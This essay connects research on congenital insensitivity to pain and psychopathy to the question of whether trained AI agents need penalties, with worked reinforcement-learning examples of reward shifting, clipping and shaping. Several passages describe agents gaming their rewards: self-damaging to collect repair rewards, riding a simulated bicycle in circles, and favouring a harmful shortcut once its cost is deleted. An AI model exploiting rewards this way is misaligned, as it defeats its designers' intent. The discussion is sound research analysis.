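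In *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019) ran two experiments with 98 students in total. Students with stronger psychopathic traits performed as well as the others. But when the researchers fitted a reinforcement learning model to the students' choices, they found that, in the part of the task involving losses, those with stronger traits adjusted less after outcomes that were better than expected, such as when an expected loss didn't come. These outcomes probably help strengthen avoidance, so a person who learns less from them might be slower to settle on the safe choice.

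Dolan (2024), in *People with psychopathic traits fail to learn from painful outcomes*, describes a study of physical pain by Dimana Atanassova and colleagues. The researchers recruited 106 people from the general population and measured how well each tolerated electric shocks. Participants then chose repeatedly between two options. A wrong choice lost them money in one part of the experiment and brought a shock in the other. People with stronger psychopathic traits were less sensitive to the shocks, and they tended to return to their initial beliefs after a painful result but not after losing money. None of the participants had a criminal conviction, so the result may not apply to people with severe psychopathy.

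Meta-analyses give little support to the idea that people are callous because they fail to learn from punishment. *Executive functions in psychopathy* (Burghart, Schmidt and Mier, 2024) combined 50 studies, covering 5,694 people, of abilities such as planning and holding back a response. Poor performance was associated with impulsive and antisocial traits but not with callous and manipulative ones. Someone who keeps pressing the key may therefore be impulsive without being callous. They may also be more excited than other players by the chance of winning, and just as bothered by losing.

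Because of this ambiguity, the 2025 meta-analysis *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* includes a second calculation of the correlation between psychopathy and emotional responsiveness, without the gambling and key-pressing tasks. The result was 0.01, with a plausible range from −0.13 to 0.14. The analysis casts doubt on the idea that psychopathic people are emotionally unresponsive in general, but it is weak evidence about punishment learning because it covered only eight studies, and only one of them tested whether people learned to fear a cue.

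### Feeling a harm, recognising it and caring about it

Having felt a harm is different from recognising it in someone else or caring that they are suffering. People with CIP have felt little or no pain, but they recognise it from a face or a description, and they score normally for empathy.

Low sensitivity to pain may make people worse at estimating other people's pain without making them care less about it. Atanassova, Brazil and colleagues, in *Pain sensitivity mediates the relationship between empathy for pain and psychopathic traits*, found that people who were less sensitive to electric shocks also rated other people's pain lower. This partly explained why people with psychopathic traits judged others to be in less pain. PsyPost's *people with psychopathic traits feel less pain and assume others do too* notes that the explanation did not hold for pain from cold or pressure. People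 with CIP also underestimated the pain of the people in Danziger's clips. If feeling little pain were enough to make people callous, they should be the most callous of all, but there is no sign of that in their empathy scores.

Psychologists have often described psychopathy as the opposite case, in which a person recognises suffering but doesn't care. Some evidence fits this description. In *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing*, people looked at pictures of hands and feet in painful situations. Those with callous traits showed a weaker brain response only when thinking about how concerned they felt, not when thinking about how much it hurt. But they also rated the pain lower, so their recognition of it may have been impaired too. A meta-analysis by Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, found that people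 with stronger psychopathic traits were worse at working out what others think and feel.

Psychopathic people's lack of caring is less certain than the definition of psychopathy implies. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* discusses a review of 66 studies that found little evidence that psychopathic people differ from others in their capacity for empathy. The review isn't conclusive, because more than a third of those studies reported their results incompletely. Congenital insensitivity to pain (CIP) is clearer evidence that people can recognise a harm and care about it without having felt it.

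However, people who say on a questionnaire that they care about others may not act on it, and Danziger's experiments did not test whether people with CIP would give up anything to spare someone else pain. Ioumpa, Gallo and colleagues (2023) used a task that could measure this, in which participants saw a person who appeared to be in pain and could donate money to reduce the pain. Mirror-pain synaesthetes, who physically feel the pain they see in others, were more willing to help than other participants. Sharing someone's pain may therefore strengthen the wish to help, even if people can have that wish without sharing the pain.

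Concern for others is also more than a by-product of avoiding one's own pain. The Psychonomic Society's *Watching your brain wince* reports that people will pay more to spare someone else electric shocks than to spare themselves. The evidence on how people who feel little pain treat others in daily life is mostly anecdotal, such as Jo Cameron's reputation for kindness.

People with CIP still experience scolding, loneliness and bereavement. If they understand physical pain by comparing it with emotional pain, as Danziger suggests, unpleasant experiences may have helped teach them to care about other people. Their empathy shows that concern for others can develop without physical pain, but not that it can develop without any aversive signal.

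## The argument from human cases to trained agents

People with CIP get hurt more than other people, but many hold jobs, and they care about others' pain. These facts bear on machines only through a further argument, which has four premises:

1. CIP and similar conditions remove an aversive signal and change little else.
2. People with these conditions differ measurably from other people in how well they avoid harm.
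3. The missing signal explains the difference.
4. Penalties do for a trained agent what pain does for a person.

If all four are true, training an agent without penalties should affect its behaviour roughly as being born without pain affects a person's.

### How the argument reaches opposite conclusions

Some people conclude from the injuries that agents need penalties. *The Consciousness of Pain* cites the tissue damage and much shorter lives of people with pain deficiency as the most direct evidence that our species could not do without pain. By the same reasoning, an agent that never received a penalty would be reckless. Others focus on the survivors and conclude that an agent could learn most of what it needs without penalties. They can point to the Maltese patients with jobs, or to Jo Cameron, who raised two children before anyone noticed her condition.

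Both sides can accept all four premises, because they differ over how much harm an agent may do and still count as avoiding it. If the standard is reaching middle age with a job, people with CIP can meet it, but few meet a standard of keeping both feet healthy. Engineers usually need a standard closer to the second. The Maltese patients had about 14 operations each, and a machine with a comparable record would not count as safe.

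The shorter lives are weaker evidence than the injuries, since the best-documented deaths in CIP are from overheating.

### What CIP removes besides unpleasantness

GeneReviews defines CIP as an absence of nociception, so people with the condition lose the detection of damage along with its unpleasantness. This is like unplugging a robot's damage sensor. Deleting the penalty but leaving the sensor connected would be closer to pain asymbolia, in which people feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. A language model trained without penalties also keeps whatever it has read about burns and poisons. CIP therefore removes more than deleting penalties would, so it is a poor guide to how much harm deleting them would cause.

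Some genetic forms impair more than the ability to feel pain. According to GeneReviews, people with NTRK1 disease always have lower intellectual ability than their unaffected relatives, so even a comparison between siblings can't separate the effects of feeling no pain from those of reduced understanding. Their weakened immunity also turns small wounds into serious infections.

Nociceptors may also help tissue heal. Corneal transplants fail more often in people with CIP, presumably because the new cornea gets no nociceptive nerve fibres. An eye that heals badly accumulates damage however careful the person is, and nothing in a trained agent corresponds to this.

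SCN9A disease comes closest to removing pain alone. According to GeneReviews, people with SCN9A disease have a normal corneal reflex, which makes them blink when something touches the eye, while people with PRDM12 disease lack it. Comparing eye injuries in the two groups might show how well a reflex protects people who feel no pain. The comparison would be imperfect because people with PRDM12 disease also make too few tears, which damages the eye.

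### Which people doctors count

Nobody has measured injury rates in CIP against a proper comparison group. The known cases probably exaggerate how much more often people with CIP are injured, because parents seek a diagnosis when a child keeps getting hurt. GeneReviews notes that doctors now consider CIP much more often than they used to, partly because of media stories, so the known cases also depend on who has heard of the condition.

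Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people have CIP and 50 of them suffer severe injuries in childhood. Doctors diagnose 40 of these 50, but only 5 of the 50 with milder histories. Severe injuries then appear in 40 of the 45 diagnosed patients, or 89 per cent, compared with 50 per cent of everyone with CIP.

Early deaths could bias the count in the other direction. CIP is hard to diagnose by examination before about age five, so a child who dies at two may never appear in a case series. Doctors also sometimes include people who can feel pain. GeneReviews reports that some children were wrongly judged insensitive because the test did not hurt enough.

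Genetic tests on every brother and sister of a known patient would find siblings with CIP whether or not they had been injured. The measured difference in injuries between people with and without CIP would probably shrink, but it is unlikely to disappear, because children who feel pain very rarely bite off their fingertips or the ends of their tongues.

### The aversive signals that remain

Even a well-measured difference in injuries would not show how much protection pain normally provides, because other things protect people with CIP. Parents who know about the condition watch the child closely. Fear, disgust and other people's disapproval also remain, and the British girl who stopped biting her fingers was upset by the sight of blood. If these protections grow stronger to make up for the missing pain, the difference understates pain's normal effect. Impulsiveness in NTRK1 disease and the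 loss of smell in SCN9A disease make the difference overstate it, and no one knows how far these errors cancel out.

People who survive with CIP are weak evidence that agents can learn to avoid harm without penalties, because these people still receive other aversive signals. A child with CIP who hears a parent shout as she reaches for a kettle receives something much like a penalty. The survivors show that people can learn a good deal without one kind of aversive signal, but an agent trained without penalties would lack all of them. A closer human comparison would be a child who felt no pain, fear, disgust or shame, but there is no well-studied group of such children.

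### Pain as an interruption and as a lesson

Someone who pushes a hand into a bramble feels a thorn and stops, and may wear gloves next time. The pain changes both what the person is doing and what they will do later. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025), a review of computer models of pain, describes the second role as supplying a punishment signal for credit assignment, or working out which earlier action led to a result.

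People can also learn when pain they expect does not come. *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain* gives the example of a patient who bends a knee some weeks after surgery, finds that it no longer hurts and learns that the movement is safe again. People with CIP cannot learn this way either, because a broken knee hurts them no more than a healed one.

Pain is useful as an interruption only if the person can still do something about it. *Controllability changes pain perception by increasing the precision of expectations* makes this point when it describes pain as a control signal. Similarly, a damage sensor protects a robot only if the robot's policy changes its behavior in response to the reading.

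The urge to withdraw also affects what an agent learns. The 2025 review describes simulations in which researchers built a fear bias towards pulling back into a learner. The bias made learning safer but made the learner less efficient at collecting rewards. The researchers then proposed that the bias should be strong only while the learner is uncertain, and tested the idea on people. A penalty in the reward includes no such reflex, so an agent may need to be damaged several times before the penalty changes its behaviour enough.

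A training penalty can teach an agent to avoid a harmful action, but it can't interrupt that action during use, because penalties stop once engineers fix the weights and deploy the agent. A person who can feel pain gets a new signal each time they touch a hot stove. A model with fixed weights and a harmful habit will be as likely to repeat it after the thousandth time as after the first, unless someone retrains the model or gives it a record of what happened.

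Training can nevertheless provide much of the caution that people get from pain. Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, simulated floor layers whose knees wore out at different, hidden rates. Workers who did not know which tasks were gentle lasted until age 55.2 on average. With a pain-like signal and a memory of it, the same workers lasted until 59.6. Maass also trained agents on a population of such knees before testing them. These agents lasted until 59.2 without the signal, and adding it gained them only about eight months because they had already learned to spare their knees. However, they were tested on knees from the same population they had trained on, and would probably have done worse with an unfamiliar kind of damage.

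### Whether a penalty is more like natural selection

Natural selection also shapes behaviour but plays no part in individual decisions. Ancestors that ignored injuries left fewer descendants, but a person deciding whether to put down a hot pan receives no signal from natural selection. *The value of consciousness* argues that selection matched pleasant and unpleasant feelings to the approximate survival value of things, so an animal can follow its feelings without understanding why they help.

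*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes a parallel between evolution and machine learning in order to criticise it. In this parallel, evolution edits the brain through the genome and a training algorithm edits the policy, while the brain and the policy do the acting. Reinforcement learning is often described in a similar way. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward shapes a network's habits of thought, and that the network need not come to value the reward itself. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* likewise treats training as selection among patterns of thought, which survive if they produce behaviour that gets them selected. These descriptions leave open what the agent ends up wanting, and some researchers expect powerful systems to pursue reward for its own sake.

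| | Natural selection | Pain | Training penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Over generations | Usually soon after damage, and often until it heals | During training |
| What it changes | Which genes spread | Present behaviour and later choices | The network's weights |
| What it responds to | Survival and reproduction over a whole life | Often one movement and one part of the body | Anything from one action to a whole game |
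| Whether it continues in use | No individual receives it | Yes | Not once the weights are fixed |

Penalties are usually more precise than natural selection. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on training a network to play Pong, a video game like table tennis. Suppose the network plays 100 games, makes 200 decisions in each, and wins 12. Training makes all 2,400 decisions from the won games more likely and the other 17,600 less likely, including any good shots in lost games. This is crude compared with the pain of a thorn, from which a person can identify the mistake much more exactly. But after roughly 200,000 games, the network played slightly better than the game's built-in opponent, and methods of this kind need only a third to a tenth as much experience as methods that imitate evolution.

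The critic of the evolution analogy prefers to compare the genome to the programmers' code, a person's lifetime of learning to training, and the adult's behaviour to the trained agent. A training penalty then matches pain, at least in its role in learning. One reason to favour this comparison is that the genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the cortex has more than 100 trillion connections. The genome therefore could not encode much knowledge of particular dangers, and people must learn most of it. Training has no such limit and can store an agent's knowledge of dangers such as hot stoves directly in its weights.

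Even this comparison fails once training ends, because people never stop learning. The same essay notes that a person revises their ideas in the middle of a conversation, whereas GPT-3, an early large language model, ran without the algorithm that had trained it. This difference may shrink, since *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* predicts that the motivations of AI systems will change during use as they gain better memory and continual learning. If an agent's weights kept changing in response to its mistakes, penalties would resemble pain much more closely.

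The fourth premise is therefore partly right. A penalty can teach as pain does, but it is absent when an agent with fixed weights is in use, just as natural selection is absent from a person's daily life. Two theories of why pain hurts suggest that this difference between penalties and pain matters.

### Branwen's two-level theory

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen argues that many successful systems learn on two levels. A fast method makes most of the decisions using convenient measures that may be misleading, and a slower measure that is hard to fake corrects the fast method. For example, a company can plan around any internal target, such as its number of daily users, but it eventually goes bankrupt if the target doesn't lead to profit.

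Branwen's example from AI is a population of 30 programs that DeepMind trained to play capture the flag in the video game Quake. Each program learned quickly from points scored during a match. But a program that learned only from points could score many and still lose, so the researchers also ran a slower selection across the population. This selection favoured programs that won matches, and adjusted the weight each program gave to different kinds of points.

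On this theory, planning is the fast method in people, and the condition of the body is the check on it. Branwen considers an imaginary mind, described by the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella, for which running across burning sand towards water would feel good because the plan requires it. Such a mind would do well if the plan were correct. If the water were not there, or the sand were hotter than expected, nothing would make it reconsider, and it could happily run until it was crippled. An ordinary runner can also decide to bear the pain, but the pain keeps counting against the plan whatever the runner believes, and eventually outweighs it if the expected reward doesn't come.

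Branwen adds that curiosity would be dangerous without pain, because few experiences are as novel as injuring oneself. This is one reason to expect a curious agent with no penalties to harm itself. Tanya, who painted with the blood from her bitten finger, may be a human example, though she was only a toddler.

Branwen allows that a superintelligent machine might not need painful pain if it could plan flawless movements a thousand times a second, accounting for every possible kind of damage. An amoeba might not need it either, since it has no real choices to make. The need for pain depends on how often an agent's plans are wrong, so evidence from people may not transfer to an agent that plans much better or worse.

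One objection is that pain is a fallible measure of injury. Chronic pain can continue when nothing is being damaged, and bed sores form in people who feel nothing wrong. In slides from 2026, the philosopher de Font Reaulx proposes that the brain's reward signals are evidence about a deeper value, which the mind tries to estimate. If pain is such evidence, a good planner should sometimes discount it, as a patient does when exercising a stiff knee that has healed. Branwen could reply that pain only has to be harder to reason away than a plan. That is enough for the theory, but it makes pain a useful check rather than an infallible measure of the body's condition.

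The theory also doesn't show that the check has to hurt. A robot's designers could build in a switch that turns off the motor whenever the force gets too high, and make sure the planning software cannot disable it. Brand's volunteers defeated his shocks because they could disconnect a wire. A cut-off switch is less flexible than pain, since a person can choose to burn a hand to escape a fire. Designers could instead give damage a fixed penalty that the planner has to include and cannot change. Branwen's human evidence cannot settle whether such a penalty would be enough, because people with CIP lack the information about damage as well as the hurt.

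If Branwen is right, penalties in training are a poor substitute for pain. They can teach an agent to make better plans, but they don't correct a bad plan while the agent is carrying it out. Correcting it then would require a real-time measure of damage that the agent cannot ignore.

### Pain as the price of acting

In *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*, Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021) imagine a self-driving car that has learned to value avoiding danger, with this value directly controlling how it drives. The car seems able to stay safe without feeling anything, so they ask why people are not built the same way. A reflex can pull a hand away from harm, and learning what to avoid requires only information, so neither seems to explain why pain hurts.

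Their answer comes from the theory of honest signals in biology. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so a peahen can trust it as a sign of quality. Begging takes energy, which discourages nestlings that aren't hungry from making as much noise as hungry ones.

Kolodny and colleagues suggest that something similar happens inside one brain. They start from a learner split into a critic and an actor, but they suppose many actors compete, each with its own plan and a score that reflects its confidence. Before an actor can take control, it must give up part of its score. The amount is the same for every actor, and the person experiences the deduction as pain. Good results restore the score of the actor responsible.

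This could weed out overconfident plans. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an actor spends 3 units on each bid and gets 5 back if its plan works. An actor whose plan works 80 per cent of the time gains 1 unit per bid on average, while one whose plan works 40 per cent of the time loses 1. If the second actor starts with 10 units, it will have about 2 left after eight bids, too few to bid again.

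The theory explains how people can act in spite of pain. Someone carrying a very hot pot may hold on until it is back on the stove, because dropping it would be worse than a burn. In the theory's terms, the actor that favours holding on has enough confidence to pay. Kolodny and colleagues locate the actors in loops that connect the cortex with the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions. Anatomists have distinguished about 50 such pathways in the mouse, but the existence of parallel loops doesn't show that they hold accounts or make bids.

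Kolodny and colleagues raise the most damaging objection themselves. They ask why felt pain should work better than simply wiring the critic to suppress the actor at fault, and they answer that it "isn't necessarily" better. Evolution may have produced a system of competing actors that it could not later replace. If so, pain could be essential to the human brain but irrelevant to a machine with a different design.

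A standard critic might also achieve the same result without accounts. After each failure, it would lower its estimate of the overconfident plan's value until the agent chose something else. Kolodny and colleagues reply that confidence covers more than expected reward, including what it takes to get the reward. But a designer can subtract effort and damage from the reward, and it is unclear what the account would then add.

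The theory also has trouble with timing. Someone who touches a stove without knowing it is hot feels the burn after acting, so the pain looks more like a penalty for the action than a cost paid to take it. Kolodny and colleagues identify the feeling with the process of paying, but this assumes the link without explaining why paying a cost should feel like anything. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) lists the bidding cost only as one possible way to build a system with good or bad experiences.

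The theory predicts that an artificial actor-critic system would perform better with pain-like bidding costs than with standard reinforcement learning. Engineers could test this, but Kolodny and colleagues warn that the experiment might create artificial suffering. If the prediction is correct, ordinary penalties leave out part of what pain does, because they follow an action. The bidding cost comes before the action and would still apply after training.

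### What an ideal experiment would vary

Engineers can make exact copies of an agent, which allow a better comparison than any pair of siblings. An ideal experiment would start with these copies and vary four things separately: whether the agent can read a damage sensor, whether damage lowers its reward in training, whether the sensor keeps working after the weights are fixed, and whether the agent also learns from warnings or demonstrations.

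Some of the combinations would resemble human cases. An agent with no sensor and no penalty that still receives warnings is something like a child with CIP. An agent with the sensor but no penalty is closer to a person with asymbolia. An agent that trains with both and then loses the sensor resembles an adult with a numb hand. Maass similarly removes one factor at a time, either the signal, the weight the agent gives it, or the memory of it.

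A test of whether learned agents need penalties to avoid harm should include some agents with no earlier training. Maass shows that removing a signal from agents trained on a whole population can make the signal look almost worthless, because the agents have already learned the caution it would have taught them. Many language models pose the same problem, since they are trained on text that includes many warnings before any reward training begins.

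Researchers would need to count every agent, including those that break early, and record injuries per hour of activity. They would also need to measure how much work each agent does, because an agent can avoid injury by not moving. The hazards should include visible ones, such as a hot plate, hidden ones, such as a slowly wearing joint, and some that harm only others. Researchers would also need to be careful when removing the penalty, since a reward of zero can still discourage an action if every other action earns more.

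Hazards that first appear after training would be the most informative. If penalties do what pain does, agents trained with them should also cope better with these new dangers. If penalties work more like natural selection, the advantage should be largest for dangers that resemble those in training. To handle other dangers, an agent would need a working damage sensor and a policy that responds to it.

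## Whether a penalty differs from a smaller reward

Before researchers can test an agent trained without penalties, they have to decide what removing a penalty means. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses among a harmful action that earns −10, a neutral one that earns 0 and a useful one that earns +1. Two different changes would fit the description "training without penalties". Adding 11 to every reward, making them 1, 11 and 12, hardly affects what the agent learns, but raising only the −10 to 0 can leave it indifferent to harm.

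### Shifting, clipping and deleting

Suppose the agent stores a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so three actions with equal scores each get a probability of one third. Training then adjusts the scores to increase the average reward. The usual method, the policy gradient, changes each score in proportion to how much raising it slightly would increase that average. Karpathy's Pong network learned this way.

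Write π(a) for the probability of action a, r(a) for its reward, and r̄ for the average reward under the current policy. A small rise in the score of action a increases π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)). It also lowers the probability of every other action b at the rate π(a)π(b), because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The average reward therefore changes at the rate

π(a)(1 − π(a)) r(a) − the sum over the other actions of π(a)π(b) r(b)

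Every term contains π(a), and the terms subtracted from r(a) add up to r̄. The expression therefore simplifies to

π(a) (r(a) − r̄)

At the start, the average reward is (−10 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = −3. The differences from the average are −7 for the harmful action, +3 for the neutral one and +4 for the useful one, and the three scores change in proportion to these differences. Adding 11 to every reward raises the average to 8, so the differences are still −7, +3 and +4. Adding a constant also leaves the differences unchanged for any other starting policy, because it raises each reward and the average equally.

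Raising only the −10 to 0, which engineers call clipping, changes the result. The harmful and neutral actions are now both a third of a point below the average, so the agent learns to avoid them equally. It will still mostly avoid harm as long as the useful action is available. If that action is blocked, the agent has no reason to choose the neutral action over the harmful one. Training a language model only on its good outputs resembles clipping, because the bad outputs then count as 0.

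Removing a penalty is worse when the harmful action also achieves something. Suppose a harmful shortcut earns +1 for finishing the task and −10 for the damage, a total of −9. Without the penalty, it earns +1, the same as the useful action.

| Version | Harmful | Neutral | Useful | Differences from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | −10 | 0 | 1 | −7, +3, +4 |
| 11 added to each | 1 | 11 | 12 | −7, +3, +4 |
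| −10 clipped to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −⅓, −⅓, +⅔ |
| Harmful shortcut, with its cost | −9 | 0 | 1 | −6⅓, +2⅔, +3⅔ |
| Harmful shortcut, cost deleted | 1 | 0 | 1 | +⅓, −⅔, +⅓ |

In the last row, training makes the harmful shortcut more likely. The only action the agent learns to avoid is the neutral one.

Clipping can also cause trouble when it keeps the minus signs, because it discards the size of a penalty. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) note in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* that programs that learn Atari games usually replace each reward with −1, 0 or 1 according to its sign, which makes learning more stable. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, mentions a shooting game in which a computer-controlled character received −1 for being killed and −0.000002 for being wounded. If the designers had kept only the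 signs, being wounded would have counted as much as being killed. Clipping can also make a bad gamble look good. An action that earns +1 four times in five and −10 the fifth time averages −1.2, but it averages +0.6 once the −10 becomes −1.

CIP is more like removing a penalty than raising every reward by the same amount, because a burned hand feels no worse than a healthy one to someone with CIP. The injuries of people with CIP are therefore poor evidence about an agent whose rewards have all been raised equally.

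### How positive rewards produce negative updates

The formula gives the average update, but an agent tries one action at a time. In the simplest version of the method, the program multiplies the reward by a small step size and raises the score of the action it just took by a share of the result. If all the rewards are positive, each action becomes more likely when the agent tries it, including the harmful one.

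If the step size is 0.1 and the agent's first choice is the harmful action, the original reward of −10 lowers the probability of choosing it again from 33 per cent to about 16 per cent. The shifted reward of 1 raises it to about 36 per cent. With the shifted rewards, the agent still learns to avoid harm on average, because the neutral and useful actions get boosts 11 and 12 times as large when it tries them, which make the harmful action less likely.

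Most programs avoid this detour by subtracting a baseline from each reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, uses the average of the rewards so far. With a baseline of 8, the harmful action's reward of 1 counts as −7, and choosing it once lowers its probability to about 20 per cent. If a penalty is an update that makes a sampled action less likely, this agent receives penalties even though all its rewards are positive.

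Niekum and Stone explain in *Gradient Bandits* that subtracting a baseline is legitimate because its expected contribution is zero. When the three actions are equally likely, picking one pushes its score up by ⅔ and each of the other two scores down by ⅓. Over many choices, the pushes on each score average to zero, and they still do if all of them are multiplied by the same number.

A baseline does make the updates less noisy. In this example, with a step size of 1, their total variance (a measure of how far single updates stray from the average) is about 51 with the shifted rewards and no baseline, about 14 with the original rewards, and about 8 with the baseline. An agent with noisier updates needs more experience to learn the same thing, and a run of bad luck can push it further towards the harmful action.

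The baseline also rises as the agent improves. Once the agent chooses the useful action 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent, its average shifted reward is 11.4. The neutral action still earns 11, but that is now below average, so choosing it makes the agent less likely to choose it again. Early in training, the same reward would have made the agent more likely to repeat it.

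### When the agent can end the episode

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged only if the agent cannot change how many rewards it receives. Suppose it can stop at once for a total of 0 or carry on for ten steps with a reward of −1 each. Carrying on gives a total of −10, so the best policy is to stop. If the designers add 2 to the reward for each step, carrying on gives a total of 10 and becomes the better choice.

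Tomasik shows that if an agent lives for T steps, adding a constant c to each reward adds cT to its total. When T is fixed, this amount is the same whatever the agent does. When the agent's actions affect T, a positive constant gives it a reason to prolong the episode, and a negative one gives it a reason to end the episode, even by dying.

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal on a grid. The best policy is to take the shortest route. If the designers subtract the average reward, every step earns 0 and all routes are equally good, including those that never reach the goal. If each step earned +1 instead, the best policy would be to avoid the goal.

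An agent that earns positive rewards can have a strong reason to stay alive even if dying carries no explicit penalty. Wan and colleagues trained simulated walking robots in two ways. In the first, a robot that fell lost 10 points, returned to its starting position and kept earning. In the second, training counted only the rewards up to the fall. With the SAC algorithm, a humanoid robot trained the first way later fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps, while one trained the second way fell about once.

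The second robot lost far more by falling, which explains the difference. It earned about 6 points a step. Most such agents value a future reward slightly less for each step they must wait, and the discount factor is the fraction of its value that remains after one step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that loses all future rewards loses about 6 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 600 points, compared with 10 for a fall in the first version. But the second robot also earned less, about 6.2 points a step compared with 8.0, because the first moved more aggressively despite the falls.

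Wan and colleagues also varied the explicit penalty for a fall. When they raised it from 1 point to 100, the humanoid trained with SAC fell 2 times instead of 215 and earned almost the same reward, not counting the penalties. But the larger penalty didn't help a four-legged robot trained with another algorithm, TD3, which earned about a third less and flipped over at least as often.

### Exploration and noise

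Adding a constant to every reward can make the best policy harder to find, even when it leaves that policy unchanged. The robot that passes a hot plate started with both estimates at 0, and after a single touch it preferred walking past.

Adding 11 to both rewards means that touching earns 1 and walking past earns 12. The first touch raises the estimate for touching to 0.5, while the estimate for walking past is still 0. The robot now prefers to touch the plate, and on average it will do so nine more times before an occasional exploratory choice takes it past. If the designers had also raised both starting estimates by 11, the robot would have behaved exactly as it did with the original rewards. The extra burns come from the mismatch between the rewards and the starting estimates, not from the lack of a negative reward.

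*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same thing happens in neural networks, whose estimates usually start near 0. If every reward is positive, untried actions look worse than familiar ones, so the agent sticks to what it knows. The agent explores if every reward is negative, because untried actions then look better.

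In one experiment by Sun and colleagues, an agent crossing a maze received a reward only at the far corner. Lowering every reward by a constant helped it learn faster than a standard method that encourages visits to unfamiliar places. Part of the gain may have come from the added penalty for lingering, if reaching the corner ended the episode. Sun and colleagues also trained agents on fixed records of past behaviour, so the agents could not try an action and see the result. Raising every reward helped these agents and lowering every reward hurt them, presumably because caution is useful to an agent that cannot check its mistakes.

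An agent whose rewards are all negative may therefore be more likely to try unknown actions, some of which could be dangerous. If its rewards are all positive, it may avoid new dangers but keep a harmful habit because it never tries anything better.

Large constants cause a further problem in agents that estimate the long-run value of each situation. Adding c to every reward adds c ÷ (1 − γ) to each of these values, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, an extra 100 points per step adds 10,000 to every value. The network has to learn this large number separately for each situation, and an error that is small relative to 10,000 can still hide the differences in value that the agent needs to choose actions.

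Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a loop of three situations, A, B and C, in which moving from A to B earns 3 points and the other moves earn nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values of A, B and C are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. If the average reward of 1 point per step is subtracted from each reward, the values become 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. B now has a negative value although nothing bad happens there, because the agent has just collected its 3 points and must wait longest for more.

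Another experiment tested a program that decided which jobs to accept when it had few free servers. Accepted jobs earned 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and rejected ones earned nothing. Adding or subtracting 4 or 8 points to or from every reward substantially changed how the program learned, even though it did not change the best policy. When the program estimated its average reward and subtracted it from each reward, a method called reward centering, it learned about equally well regardless of the points added or subtracted.

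Wan and colleagues found much larger effects in simulated robots. They added 100 to every reward in 15 tasks and trained four algorithms on each. Performance fell in 59 of the 60 combinations, and in 13 of them the trained robot did worse than one that moved at random. Subtracting 100 from every reward hurt performance similarly, so the problem was the constant's size rather than its sign. Reward centering removed the drop in performance.

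If an agent does worse after a researcher adds a constant to remove negative rewards, that does not show that agents need penalties. The same agent might recover with centred rewards, some of which are negative because they average about zero. Another agent might do well without centring because its algorithm already subtracts a baseline.

### Rewarding recovery instead of punishing injury

Designers who dislike penalties might instead reward an agent for repairing itself. Suppose an injury carries no penalty and a repair earns 5 points. The agent can then earn 5 points at any time by damaging itself and repairing the damage. Tomasik takes this example from lecture notes by the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert. Rewarding an escape from danger has the same flaw, because the agent must get into danger to earn the reward. Tomasik compares this with people who become addicted to the endorphins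 released by self-harm.

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, because it collected the reward each time it moved towards the goal and lost nothing when it moved away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace such bugs to rewards that lack a particular form. The remedy, potential-based shaping, gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

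F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is 0 when the agent is healthy, −2 when it is bruised and −5 when it has a broken part, then with no discounting (γ = 1) the agent loses 2 points going from healthy to bruised, loses another 3 going from bruised to broken, and gains 5 from a full repair, for a total of 0. Any loop gives the same total, because the agent gains the potential of each state when it enters and loses it when it leaves. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal, so that the agent loses as many points riding away as it gains riding back.

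The agent still gains nothing by causing a break and then repairing it when future rewards are discounted. With γ at 0.9, it loses 0.9 × 5, or 4.5 points, for the break. It earns 5 points for the repair on the next step, but the one-step delay reduces their value to 0.9 × 5, or 4.5 points, so the total is again 0.

Adding rewards of this form never changes which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, without knowing more about the environment, a designer can't be sure that any other added reward will leave the best policy unchanged. A later paper, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022), extends this result by working out all the reward changes that preserve the best policies.

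Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping in which every state has the same potential. It is safe in tasks that never end but risky in tasks that do, because the potential has to be 0 once an episode is over. If the constant is 2 and the discount factor is 0.9, the last step would need an extra 20 points, rather than the 2 that the constant adds, to make up for the later additions that the agent gives up by stopping.

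But this guarantee also means that shaping cannot give an agent a lasting reason to avoid injury. If an injury subtracts 5 points and the repair adds all 5 back, the agent loses only the time it could have spent earning other rewards. To make injury worth avoiding in itself, designers need a penalty that recovery does not fully cancel. Similarly, if relief exactly made up for the pain of a broken arm, a person's only reason to be careful would be the months in plaster.

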